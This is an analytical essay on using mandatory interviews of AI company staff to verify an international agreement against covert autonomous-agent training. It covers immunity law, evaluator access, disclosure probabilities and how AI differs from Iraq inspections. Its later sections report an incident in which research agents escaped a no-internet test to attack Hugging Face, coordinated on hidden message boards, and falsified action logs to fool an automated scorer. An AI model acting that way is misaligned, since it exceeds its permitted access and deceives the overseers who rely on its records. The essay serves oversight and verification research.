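In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would limit any duty to answer inspectors' questions, because nobody has to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. Companies do not have this privilege, and it does not protect an employee whose answers would only embarrass her employer or get her fired or sued. If a law made it a crime to train autonomous agents, an engineer who had knowingly trained one could refuse to describe the work, but a technician who had installed the chips without knowing their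 purpose would probably have to answer.

The government can overcome a refusal by giving the witness immunity. A court orders her to testify, and prosecutors then cannot use her answers, or any evidence derived from them, against her. If she still refuses, the court can jail her for contempt, and if she lies, she can be tried for perjury. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). Immunity makes it harder to convict her later, because prosecutors have to show that all their evidence is independent of her testimony. It is usually worth granting anyway, since finding a covert project early matters more than punishing one of its engineers.

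But one country's immunity does not bind another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require every member to penalise banned research, so an engineer with immunity at home might be arrested at a conference abroad. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution does not entitle a witness to stay silent. It left open a possible exception where countries had passed similar criminal laws and were gathering evidence for each other, which is roughly what such an agreement would create. The simplest solution would be for all members to promise to honour any immunity that another member grants for an interview.

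European law also gives individuals more protection than companies. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could make a company supply facts and documents but could not make it admit to an infringement. In *DB v Consob*, a 2021 insider-dealing case, the court held that a person may refuse to answer a regulator if the answers could expose her to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. Whether she can get immunity depends mostly on national law, so inspectors might get an answer in one member state but not in another.

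An international verifier has no courts or police, and American courts often will not enforce a treaty against private people until Congress passes a law to implement it. Each member of an AI agreement would therefore need a law that created a duty to answer, named a court to enforce it and provided for immunity. Such laws could work well against a company hiding a project from its own government, but they would be close to useless if the government were hiding the project, because its own prosecutors and judges would decide how hard to press the witness.

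### The company's lawyer and the engineer's own

If inspectors came to question an engineer at an American AI company, a company lawyer would probably ask to sit in. The lawyer would have some legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and objecting to confusing questions, but he would represent the company rather than the engineer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company's lawyers can have privileged conversations with its ordinary employees. The privilege belongs to the company, which can later waive it and give prosecutors what the employee said. Lawyers usually warn employees of this before an internal interview, but an engineer who has known the company's lawyer for years may still think he represents her.

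Like a minder, the lawyer learns what the inspectors know and how much the engineer told them. He can legally use this to prepare the next witness, as long as he does not encourage her to lie. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, he may even ask his client's employees not to volunteer information to the other side, if he reasonably believes that this will not harm them. An American engineer has far less to fear from him than an Iraqi chemist had from a minder. But he may be better than a minder at finding out what inspectors know, since he takes careful notes and can ask a technical colleague to explain anything he did not follow.

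An engineer's own lawyer owes his loyalty to her and has no duty to tell her manager what she says. She can tell him everything before the interview, and he can then negotiate immunity or tell her which disclosures the law protects. But companies often pay for their employees' lawyers. Professional rules forbid the company to direct the lawyer's work, but a lawyer who gets most of his clients from AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Lawyers for a company and its employees also sometimes agree to share information for a common defence, so her answers could still reach the company. An AI agreement could set up a common fund to pay for independent lawyers and forbid this kind of sharing.

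### Inspectors who can already see workers alone

Private interviews are ordinary in some American industries. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets workplace safety inspectors question employers and employees privately. The employer may accompany an inspector around the site, but inspectors normally interview ordinary workers without the employer present. They usually let a company lawyer attend interviews with managers, because a manager's statements can count as the company's. The Act forbids retaliation, but a worker has only 30 days to file a complaint.

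The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has similar rules. *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers* (1973), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets NRC inspectors consult workers privately as much as they think necessary for a thorough inspection. Company representatives may accompany the inspectors during other phases of the inspection. Workers may also tell an inspector privately about anything they believe caused a violation. If a worker requests an inspection in writing, the company gets a copy of the request, but his name is normally removed if he asks.

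When the NRC compels people to testify, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena* requires that they be kept apart unless the official in charge permits otherwise. A witness may bring a lawyer of her choice, but the agency can exclude a lawyer who also represents someone else, such as her employer, if it has "concrete evidence" that his presence would obstruct the investigation. NRC's *Sequestration of Witnesses Interviewed Under Subpoena*, a notice about the rule, discusses employers that in effect choose their employees' lawyers. The agency worried that a lawyer with several clients might have conflicts of interest that kept witnesses from answering fully and candidly.

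The agency had originally wanted more freedom to exclude lawyers. Parler (1988), the NRC's general counsel, proposed in *Promulgation of Witness / Lawyer Sequestration Rule for OI Investigations* that investigators need only a "reasonable basis" for doing so. A federal appeals court accepted the separation of witnesses in 1991 but rejected this looser standard for excluding lawyers. Concrete evidence that a shared lawyer is coordinating his clients' stories is hard to get before an interview. Investigators may suspect it because the stories match, but honest witnesses' stories often match too. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by barring lawyers who represent the company from all interviews with ordinary staff, and paying for replacements.

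There is little direct evidence of how much private interviews contribute to these inspections. In 2012 David Levine and colleagues compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with similar ones they had not picked, and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent. That is good evidence that the inspections as a whole work, but the researchers did not measure what workers said in private or whether it mattered.

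In a brochure on safety concerns, the NRC also tells workers that they can come to it at any time, but that it normally expects them to have raised the problem with their employer first. This is sensible advice about a faulty valve, which the employer probably wants to fix, but a worker who followed it about a covert project would warn the people hiding the project and reveal who had noticed it.

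### What AI laws and official inquiries allow

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. Neither the Act's provisions on these powers nor the more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) include interviews with staff. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

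The detailed rules let the Commission request broad access to the models themselves. It can ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can bring in independent experts, and the company can object to them only on limited grounds. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the officials do. Much like a private interview, this stops the company from learning what the officials are looking for, but it protects only their work on the model. The company has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings in writing, in up to 50 pages, and this procedure gives officials no way to ask an engineer an unexpected question. The Commission can also invite a company to a "structured dialogue", where the company would presumably choose who spoke for it, as Iraq did in its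 technical talks with UNSCOM.

The Commission has stronger powers in other fields. Under a 2003 regulation, its competition inspectors can ask any employee of a company they are searching to explain facts or documents, and can record the answers. They can also interview people elsewhere who consent. The EU could adapt these existing powers for AI.

American state laws on advanced AI also rely mainly on written disclosures. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It protects employees in certain safety roles who report dangers, but does not set up a programme of interviews. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports. If a later law added interviews, interviewers could check answers against these documents.

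Officials can also question AI staff under older, more general powers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies. When it investigates, the FTC can order a person to testify under oath. Managers cannot attend, because the law allows only the witness, her lawyer, the officials and a stenographer in the room, but her lawyer may also work for the company. The FTC enforces specific laws on competition and consumer protection, so it could not open an investigation just to look for a forbidden training run.

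California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In American lawsuits, each side can normally question the other's employees under oath before trial. The company's lawyers attend and can object to questions. A case may take years, so this is a slow way to learn about a project that is still running.

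Legislative inquiries, such as the Australian parliamentary hearing with OpenAI in October 2026 and the US Senate's inquiry into the company, are better suited to questioning executives. A US Senate committee can subpoena a witness and, by a two-thirds vote, ask a court to give her immunity. But a junior engineer with something to reveal would probably not choose to reveal it at a public hearing.

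### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let independent observers evaluate its most powerful models from inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI then offered outside evaluators similar access. These evaluators have no legal power over anyone, but both companies said they would have something like an employee's access, and employees can normally talk to each other.

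In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators would be able to "speak directly to employees" and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, though many details remained unsettled. Accenture, a consulting firm, was already Anthropic's business partner. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine.

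Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in October between the companies and their evaluators. One person familiar with the talks said the measures discussed to protect trade secrets included having company employees watch the evaluators work. Such an employee would in effect be a minder, and would see who came to talk even without sitting in on the conversations. Both companies had also sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, though they disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

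OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cited the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous, though he helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. OpenAI's stated reason may be true, but its remaining staff cannot easily check, and a cautious engineer would avoid evaluators either way.

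On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four evaluators. All four are research organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their access fell well short of an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and approves in advance the researchers Transluce may see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thought only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

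Apollo has published the most informative terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An NRC inspector, by contrast, can listen privately to any worker who approaches him. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen these relationships. But when evaluators ask for a particular person, the company still learns whom they are interested in.

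Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule could prevent an episode like the one in Baghdad in which a spokesman misdescribed a metallurgist's interview, and if Apollo published a refusal, readers would at least know where to look. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and when only a handful of approved people work on a subject, the company could often guess who said it.

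These are short, voluntary projects about particular technical questions. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Evaluators who work by invitation also have to consider whether they will be invited again. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. They told Reuters that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They also stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI had eventually provided. A verifier with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about offending the developer.

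### What an AI engineer would need in place of a flight abroad

Resolution 1441's offer of travel abroad would do little for most AI engineers in the United States, who are already free to leave the country. They have more reason to worry about their visas, their shares and their next job.

A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. Her husband's and children's right to stay usually depends on hers. If retaliation were banned, she might win compensation in court, but probably not within 60 days. A residence permit that did not depend on her employer would protect her much better, and it would have to be available to ordinary interviewees as well as whistleblowers.

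AI companies often pay staff partly in shares delivered over several years, and an employee who leaves early normally loses the shares not yet delivered. An agreement could require a company to keep delivering shares to anyone it dismissed soon after an interview, unless an independent body accepted its reasons. Shares that an employee already owns are harder to protect. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take such shares from some departing staff unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Even a law that bans such threats cannot easily stop the shares from losing value when the public learns that the company broke an international agreement, so an engineer may lose a lot of money by telling the truth even if nobody retaliates against her. Paying her for the loss would help, but the company could then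 argue that she had sold her testimony.

Confidentiality agreements need an explicit exception for answers to inspectors. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law. It does not mention foreign or international inspectors. An engineer who described a training method to such an inspector could breach her contract, and perhaps export controls, even though her government had agreed to the inspection. The exception should also cover truthful answers that reveal no violation. Otherwise, she would have to decide whether a violation had occurred before she knew whether she could answer.

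Future employment is probably the hardest thing to protect. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, their managers often know each other, and a rejected applicant can rarely prove why nobody hired her. Inspectors could help by routinely interviewing whole teams, so that being interviewed would not single anyone out. The verifier could also guarantee some interviewees jobs on its own staff, though it could not match the industry's pay.

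Most of these protections depend on independent courts and a lawyer who does not fear the government. In an authoritarian state, an engineer may have neither, and she may have more to fear from the government than from the company's lawyer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people and organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese engineer would want to know that her government had approved the interview and would still regard her answers as lawful afterwards. Her government could promise this in a treaty, but she would have no good way to enforce the promise.

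As in Iraq in 2002, she might be able to speak privately only if she and her family went abroad, and the same difficulties would arise. An agreement could make an invitation less suspicious by having the verifier randomly select staff every year to travel to a third country for interviews, along with their immediate families. This would still do little for her parents and cousins. The agreement could also treat a refused exit permit as a breach by the state. Governments would be more likely to accept these terms at the start, before any of them had a covert project to hide.

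## What could mandatory interviews of AI staff reveal?

Inspectors could use mandatory interviews to catch a company in false statements about its work, discover that it had left people off its staff lists, and learn which records to ask for. The interviews could not show that a company had no covert project. They will probably become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know about a project and each of them will know less about what happened.

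### One company and its thirty insiders

Suppose an agreement allows an imaginary company of 600 people to build a coding assistant that suggests fixes when programmers ask for them, but forbids the company to train autonomous agents. The company secretly trains an agent that can take over a software project and work on it for days. It uses chips in its declared data centre and describes the work in its declaration as further training for the assistant. Thirty people are involved: 15 researchers and engineers, eight cluster operators (who keep the chips running and divide them between projects), three finance staff and four managers.

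A team of thirty is small compared with those behind published models. Baker and colleagues counted the names in developers' own papers and found 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (85 of them listed as core contributors), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 (222 core) and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini (712 core). The developers did not all define "contributor" the same way, and their lists probably omit many people who could notice a violation, such as data centre maintenance staff. But those teams had no reason to stay small. A company hiding a violation would involve as few people as it could, and this one starts from a model it has already built legally.

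Baker and colleagues also list who would know about different violations. If a company misused a declared data centre, those who knew would include the researchers on the secret project, anyone who altered a legal project to disguise it, the managers who ordered it and the staff who oversee the chips. They list finance, procurement and legal staff only for hidden chips, along with builders, guards and suppliers. In the imaginary company, though, finance staff would still pay any outside firms that helped to train the agent.

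### What to ask, and what to check it against

To train an agent, engineers build task environments, where a model takes many actions in a row and a program scores the result. An assistant that suggests one fix at a time is trained on much shorter tasks.

| Who | Question | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | How many task environments did you build from January to March, and how many actions does the longest allow? | The dated history of changes to the company's code |
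| Engineer who tests models | What is the longest that a model has run without anyone stepping in? | Logs of test runs |
| Cluster operator | How many chips did the assistant have on 10 March, and which jobs did your manager tell you not to interrupt? | Scheduling logs and electricity meters |
| Finance officer | Which outside firms supplied training tasks, and how many did they deliver? | Invoices, bank payments and the suppliers' own accounts |
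| Manager | Who worked on the assistant on 1 March, and where do they work now? | Payroll, building passes and logs of who opened the code |

Suppose a researcher says that her team built 40 environments of about ten actions each, but the code history contains another 400 that allow thousands of actions. The company would then have to explain the discrepancy, and it might have a good explanation. An honest developer could build long tasks to check that its assistant does not start acting like an agent.

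The question about unattended runs works in a similar way. An assistant might finish a request in minutes, but many agents ran for several days in the OpenAI experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A five-day run at a company that builds only coding assistants would be a good reason to ask for the full log.

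All of these questions can be answered with a number, a date or a name. Even honest people give poor answers to broader questions, such as how autonomous a model is or how much of their work it could do alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys that ask such questions.

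Cluster operators could reveal a false chip count without knowing what the chips were for. If the company declares that it used 1,200 chips for the assistant and an operator remembers 2,000, inspectors can check the scheduling logs and ask about the other 800. But a careful company would declare all 2,000 and lie only about their purpose. The operator's honest answer would then support the false declaration. Electricity records would not help much either. Baker and colleagues note that power use may show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, but is too coarse to distinguish between types of training.

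Finance staff may know even less about AI, but inspectors can check their answers against records that are harder to fake. If the company bought 400 simulated offices from a contractor, the contractor has its own copy of the invoice, much as Iraq's foreign suppliers had records of the growth medium they sold. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking for spending that makes no sense for the company. Their example is a large AI developer that claims to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations.

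Managers know the most about the project's purpose but also have the most to lose by admitting it, so inspectors would do better to ask them who worked on it. If a manager names 40 members of the assistant team and the code history contains changes by 46 people, the inspectors have six more people to interview. UNMOVIC needed UNSCOM's archives to find the gaps in Iraq's list, whereas an AI company's own systems would produce a staff list in the course of ordinary work.

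Scher suggests that high-risk organisations regularly submit statements, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way or planned. An employee who knew of no such research could sign in good faith, so her signature would be weak evidence on its own. But an interviewer could ask her what she had checked before signing and whether anyone had refused.

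### What the answers could not settle

Interviews would not usually establish intent. The researcher knows that she built 400 long tasks, but her manager may have told her that they were for safety tests. The manager may say the same, and the tasks would look much the same whether or not that was true. An email or budget request from the start of the project would be better evidence of its purpose, and an interview might reveal that such a document exists.

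The difficulty gets worse when AI systems do some of the building. A manager confronted with the 400 tasks could now plausibly claim that the company's research agents had made them without permission. Inspectors should therefore also ask staff what instructions they gave the agents, and compare the answers with the stored instructions.

Interviews cannot show that no covert project exists. If 570 of a company's 600 employees truthfully deny knowing of one, their answers don't reveal what the other 30 know. How much a unanimous denial counts as evidence depends on how likely those 30 would have been to disclose a project they knew about.

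### The arithmetic of disclosure

If a project has K insiders and each independently has a probability p of disclosing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one discloses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nobody has measured p for AI staff, so the inputs here are illustrative. If p is 0.05, the chance of at least one disclosure is 79 per cent with 30 insiders and 23 per cent with five.

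The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that insiders act independently. They have the same managers, may all own shares in the company and may have had the same briefing from its lawyer. If there is a one-in-two chance that coaching silences all of them, both figures halve, to 39 and 11 per cent.

A verifier can use the same numbers to estimate how likely a company is to be cheating when everyone there denies a violation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies are cheating and that each company employs 30 people in the relevant jobs. Without coaching, all 30 would deny a violation at about 43 of the cheating companies. If nobody ever makes a false disclosure, everyone would also deny a violation at the 800 honest companies. Of the 843 companies with universal denials, 43 would therefore be cheating, or about 5 per cent, down from 20 per cent before the interviews. If cheating companies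 were as likely as not to coach their staff, all 30 would deny a violation at about 121 of them, and the share would fall only to 13 per cent.

| Insiders interviewed | Chance that at least one discloses | The same, with possible coaching | Chance of a violation after everyone denies it | The same, with possible coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
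| 30 | 79% | 39% | 5% | 13% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 99% | 49% | 0.3% | 11% |

If companies might coach their staff, interviewing more insiders soon stops helping. However many people the verifier interviews, the chance of a violation stays at or above 11 per cent even if they all deny one, because half of the cheating companies would always get a denial from everyone. Making coaching harder, for example by interviewing people at short notice and with independent lawyers, would be more useful than interviewing another hundred people.

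The result also depends heavily on p, each insider's chance of disclosing the project. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the chance that at least one of 30 insiders discloses would fall from 79 to 26 per cent, even without coaching. The operators and finance staff in the imaginary company may also not know what they are helping with, and so could not disclose it. Excluding them leaves 19 people who understand the project, and a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them discloses when p is 0.05.

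UNSCOM's experience in Iraq gives some reason to think these assumptions are too generous. In late 1994 and early 1995 it interviewed more than 50 people about the biological programme, apparently without getting a confession. If 50 of them had been insiders and p were 0.05, the chance of at least one confession would have been 92 per cent. Some of them may have known nothing, but coaching and fear are the more likely explanation for the lack of confessions.

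The assumption that nobody makes a false disclosure is also too simple. Suppose each of the company's 600 employees had a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly accusing it, out of malice or a misunderstanding. The chance of at least one false accusation would then be 45 per cent, and hearing at least one accusation would raise the verifier's estimate from 20 per cent to only about a third. A specific accusation would be much more useful, because inspectors could look for the folder, contractor or second data centre it described.

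The calculations cover only deliberate disclosure. An insider who has decided to keep quiet, or an operator who does not know that anything is wrong, may still give a number that contradicts a log. Checking answers against records therefore gives the verifier a second chance to catch the company, even if nobody is brave enough to come forward.

### How many insiders would there be in 2026?

AI companies report that their own models now do much of their research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully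 autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

OpenAI made a similar announcement on 6 September. By its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people who decide what to do and hand limited tasks to several agents at once.

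All of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Staff interviews could also help inspectors check the figures, because they could ask engineers about particular tasks and compare the answers with the company's totals.

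We also cannot infer from the figures how many people a covert project would need. A supervisor who hands a task to Claude is still an insider if she knows what the task is for, but the number of people needed could fall greatly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A hundredfold reduction would cut GPT-4's 287 contributors to about three. If p were 0.05, the chance of a disclosure from those three would be 14 per cent.

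The remaining insiders might also be less willing to talk. Scher guesses informally that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If so, the people still doing it would mostly be those who cared least about the ban or were most committed to the work, and p would probably be lower for them than for the average engineer.

Each insider would know less, too. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Each week, its review system flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did), or one or two in every 1,000, and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers. Those reviewers therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts, though other staff presumably read some while working. Anthropic's engineers also struggle to check all the code that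 Claude writes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

As the number of engineers falls, managers and data centre technicians would make up a larger share of insiders, though the technicians often could not tell an agent from a tool. Scher points out that automation also helps verification, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people. It would make sense for inspectors to spend less time interviewing engineers and more time reading the logs of the agents that have taken over their work.

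### The Hugging Face incident

For about a week in July 2026, OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents had broken into another company. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. According to Willison (2026),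 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

If inspectors had asked OpenAI's entire staff on 18 July whether its agents had attacked anyone, everyone could have sincerely said no, and even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception.

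But some employees had seen parts of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. An inspector who asked them which alerts they had closed that month, and why, would have had a good lead two weeks before the attack, even though the staff did not think they had anything to disclose.

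Three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from logs, which included about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, but they also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The researchers gave their impressions of the agents and explained how OpenAI had put the data together.

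That second subject mattered because OpenAI had chosen what the investigators saw. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 from a broader search, and the investigators revised their report substantially as they got more data. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Inspectors could use the same check on any company that supplied two sets of records, as long as it had not edited both.

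OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained about these limits and pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the site for about two months. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. Under a legal duty to answer, OpenAI could not lawfully have refused, though it is not clear that anyone there knew about the website at the time.

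METR recommends that future investigators get interviews and several other kinds of access. According to The Decoder's summary of the advice, they should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The incident only loosely resembles the case of the imaginary company, which broke the rules deliberately and so has insiders who know it did. But the incident shows that everyone can honestly deny a violation and be wrong, a possibility the disclosure arithmetic leaves out. An agreement banning autonomous agents would also have to cover accidents, because a permitted tool might start acting like an agent before the company noticed.

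### Could inspectors question the AI systems?

If AI systems do much of the AI research, inspectors might want to question them too. In some ways this would be easier than interviewing people. Inspectors could ask a thousand copies the same question separately and in different words, and nobody could pressure the copies by threatening their families or visas.

But the right system may not be available. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model that had led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Even if Wijk and colleagues had been given access, a fresh copy of a model does not normally remember what other copies did. It would have to read the logs, so its answers would be closer to an expert's opinion than to a witness's account. An agreement could at least require companies to keep old models and logs for a fixed period.

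The investigation gives some evidence of how far to trust such opinions. Wijk and colleagues could not read everything in six days, so they used agents based on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the data. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that nobody could have covered the material so quickly without AI.

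GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of it. The investigators caught no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any. A model from a different developer would be better for important questions, though using one would not remove the ordinary errors.

A company could also train a model to repeat its cover story, much as a government can coach a chemist. Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would do the opposite, requiring AI models that work as engineers to be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. They note that a company could remove this training or never include it, but the people who did so could then expose the company. The rule would therefore help ensure that there are some human insiders, though perhaps very few.

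The agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a task, were more useful than any answers the agents could have given afterwards. Investigators used the chains of thought in the transcripts to work out why agents had joined the attack. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which seemed to be small tests. But the agents did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their actions. Agents that expected an inspector to read their reasoning might behave differently.

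For now, inspectors should treat an AI system's answers as leads. They could measure its reliability by including questions whose answers they already know, and check anything important against the original logs. They should give little weight to an AI system's statement that a company has no covert project, since the company controls how the system is trained and which records it can read.

### How an AI company differs from Iraq

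Inspectors of an AI company would have some advantages that inspectors in Iraq lacked, and some new problems.

| | Iraq | An AI company | Effect on inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Factories, bomb casings, chemical residues | Chips and data centres, but little else | Worse |
| Pace | Programmes that took years | Projects that may take weeks or months | Mostly worse |
| Who did the work | People | People and AI systems | Worse |
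| Staff | Mostly unable to leave safely | Often free to change employers | Better |
| Careers | Known mainly from Iraqi lists and UN archives | Partly public | Better |
| Records | Missing, hidden or burned | Extensive and automatic | Better, if the company cannot alter them |

Testimony is more important when research leaves few physical traces. Baker and colleagues rate the physical footprint of AI chips as relatively large, but that of algorithms and training data as small. UNSCOM could weigh drums of growth medium before asking what they were for, but inspectors looking for a small AI research project might find no comparable physical evidence.

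AI research changes so fast that a fixed list of questions would go out of date. Anthropic says the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, so a question about how staff divide their work could be misleading by the next annual interview. A secret training run could also start and finish between two visits. But interviewers could ask about recent events, which is easier than asking about events from 12 years earlier, as UNMOVIC had to. An AI engineer can probably remember what she ran last month, and the log may still exist.

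Inspectors' biggest advantage is probably that AI staff often change jobs. An engineer who leaves a covert project may go to a competitor, where her old manager cannot see whom she talks to. Inspectors should therefore interview people who have left, starting with those who left suddenly. Hussein Kamel and his cousin were useful to UNSCOM partly because they were already out of Iraq. But high turnover also creates false leads, because people disappear from a team's records for many ordinary reasons. Former staff may also still own shares in the company, which would give them a reason to protect it.

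Public careers would help inspectors find the people they need. Many AI researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and list their jobs online, so inspectors could notice if several specialists in training agents joined a company that claimed to build only coding assistants. Some specialities are small enough that inspectors could offer nearly everyone in them a private conversation. For example, a state that wanted to disable monitoring features in its chips would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there were 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. Inspectors would learn less about people whose employers no longer let them publish, who are the most likely to work on a secret project.

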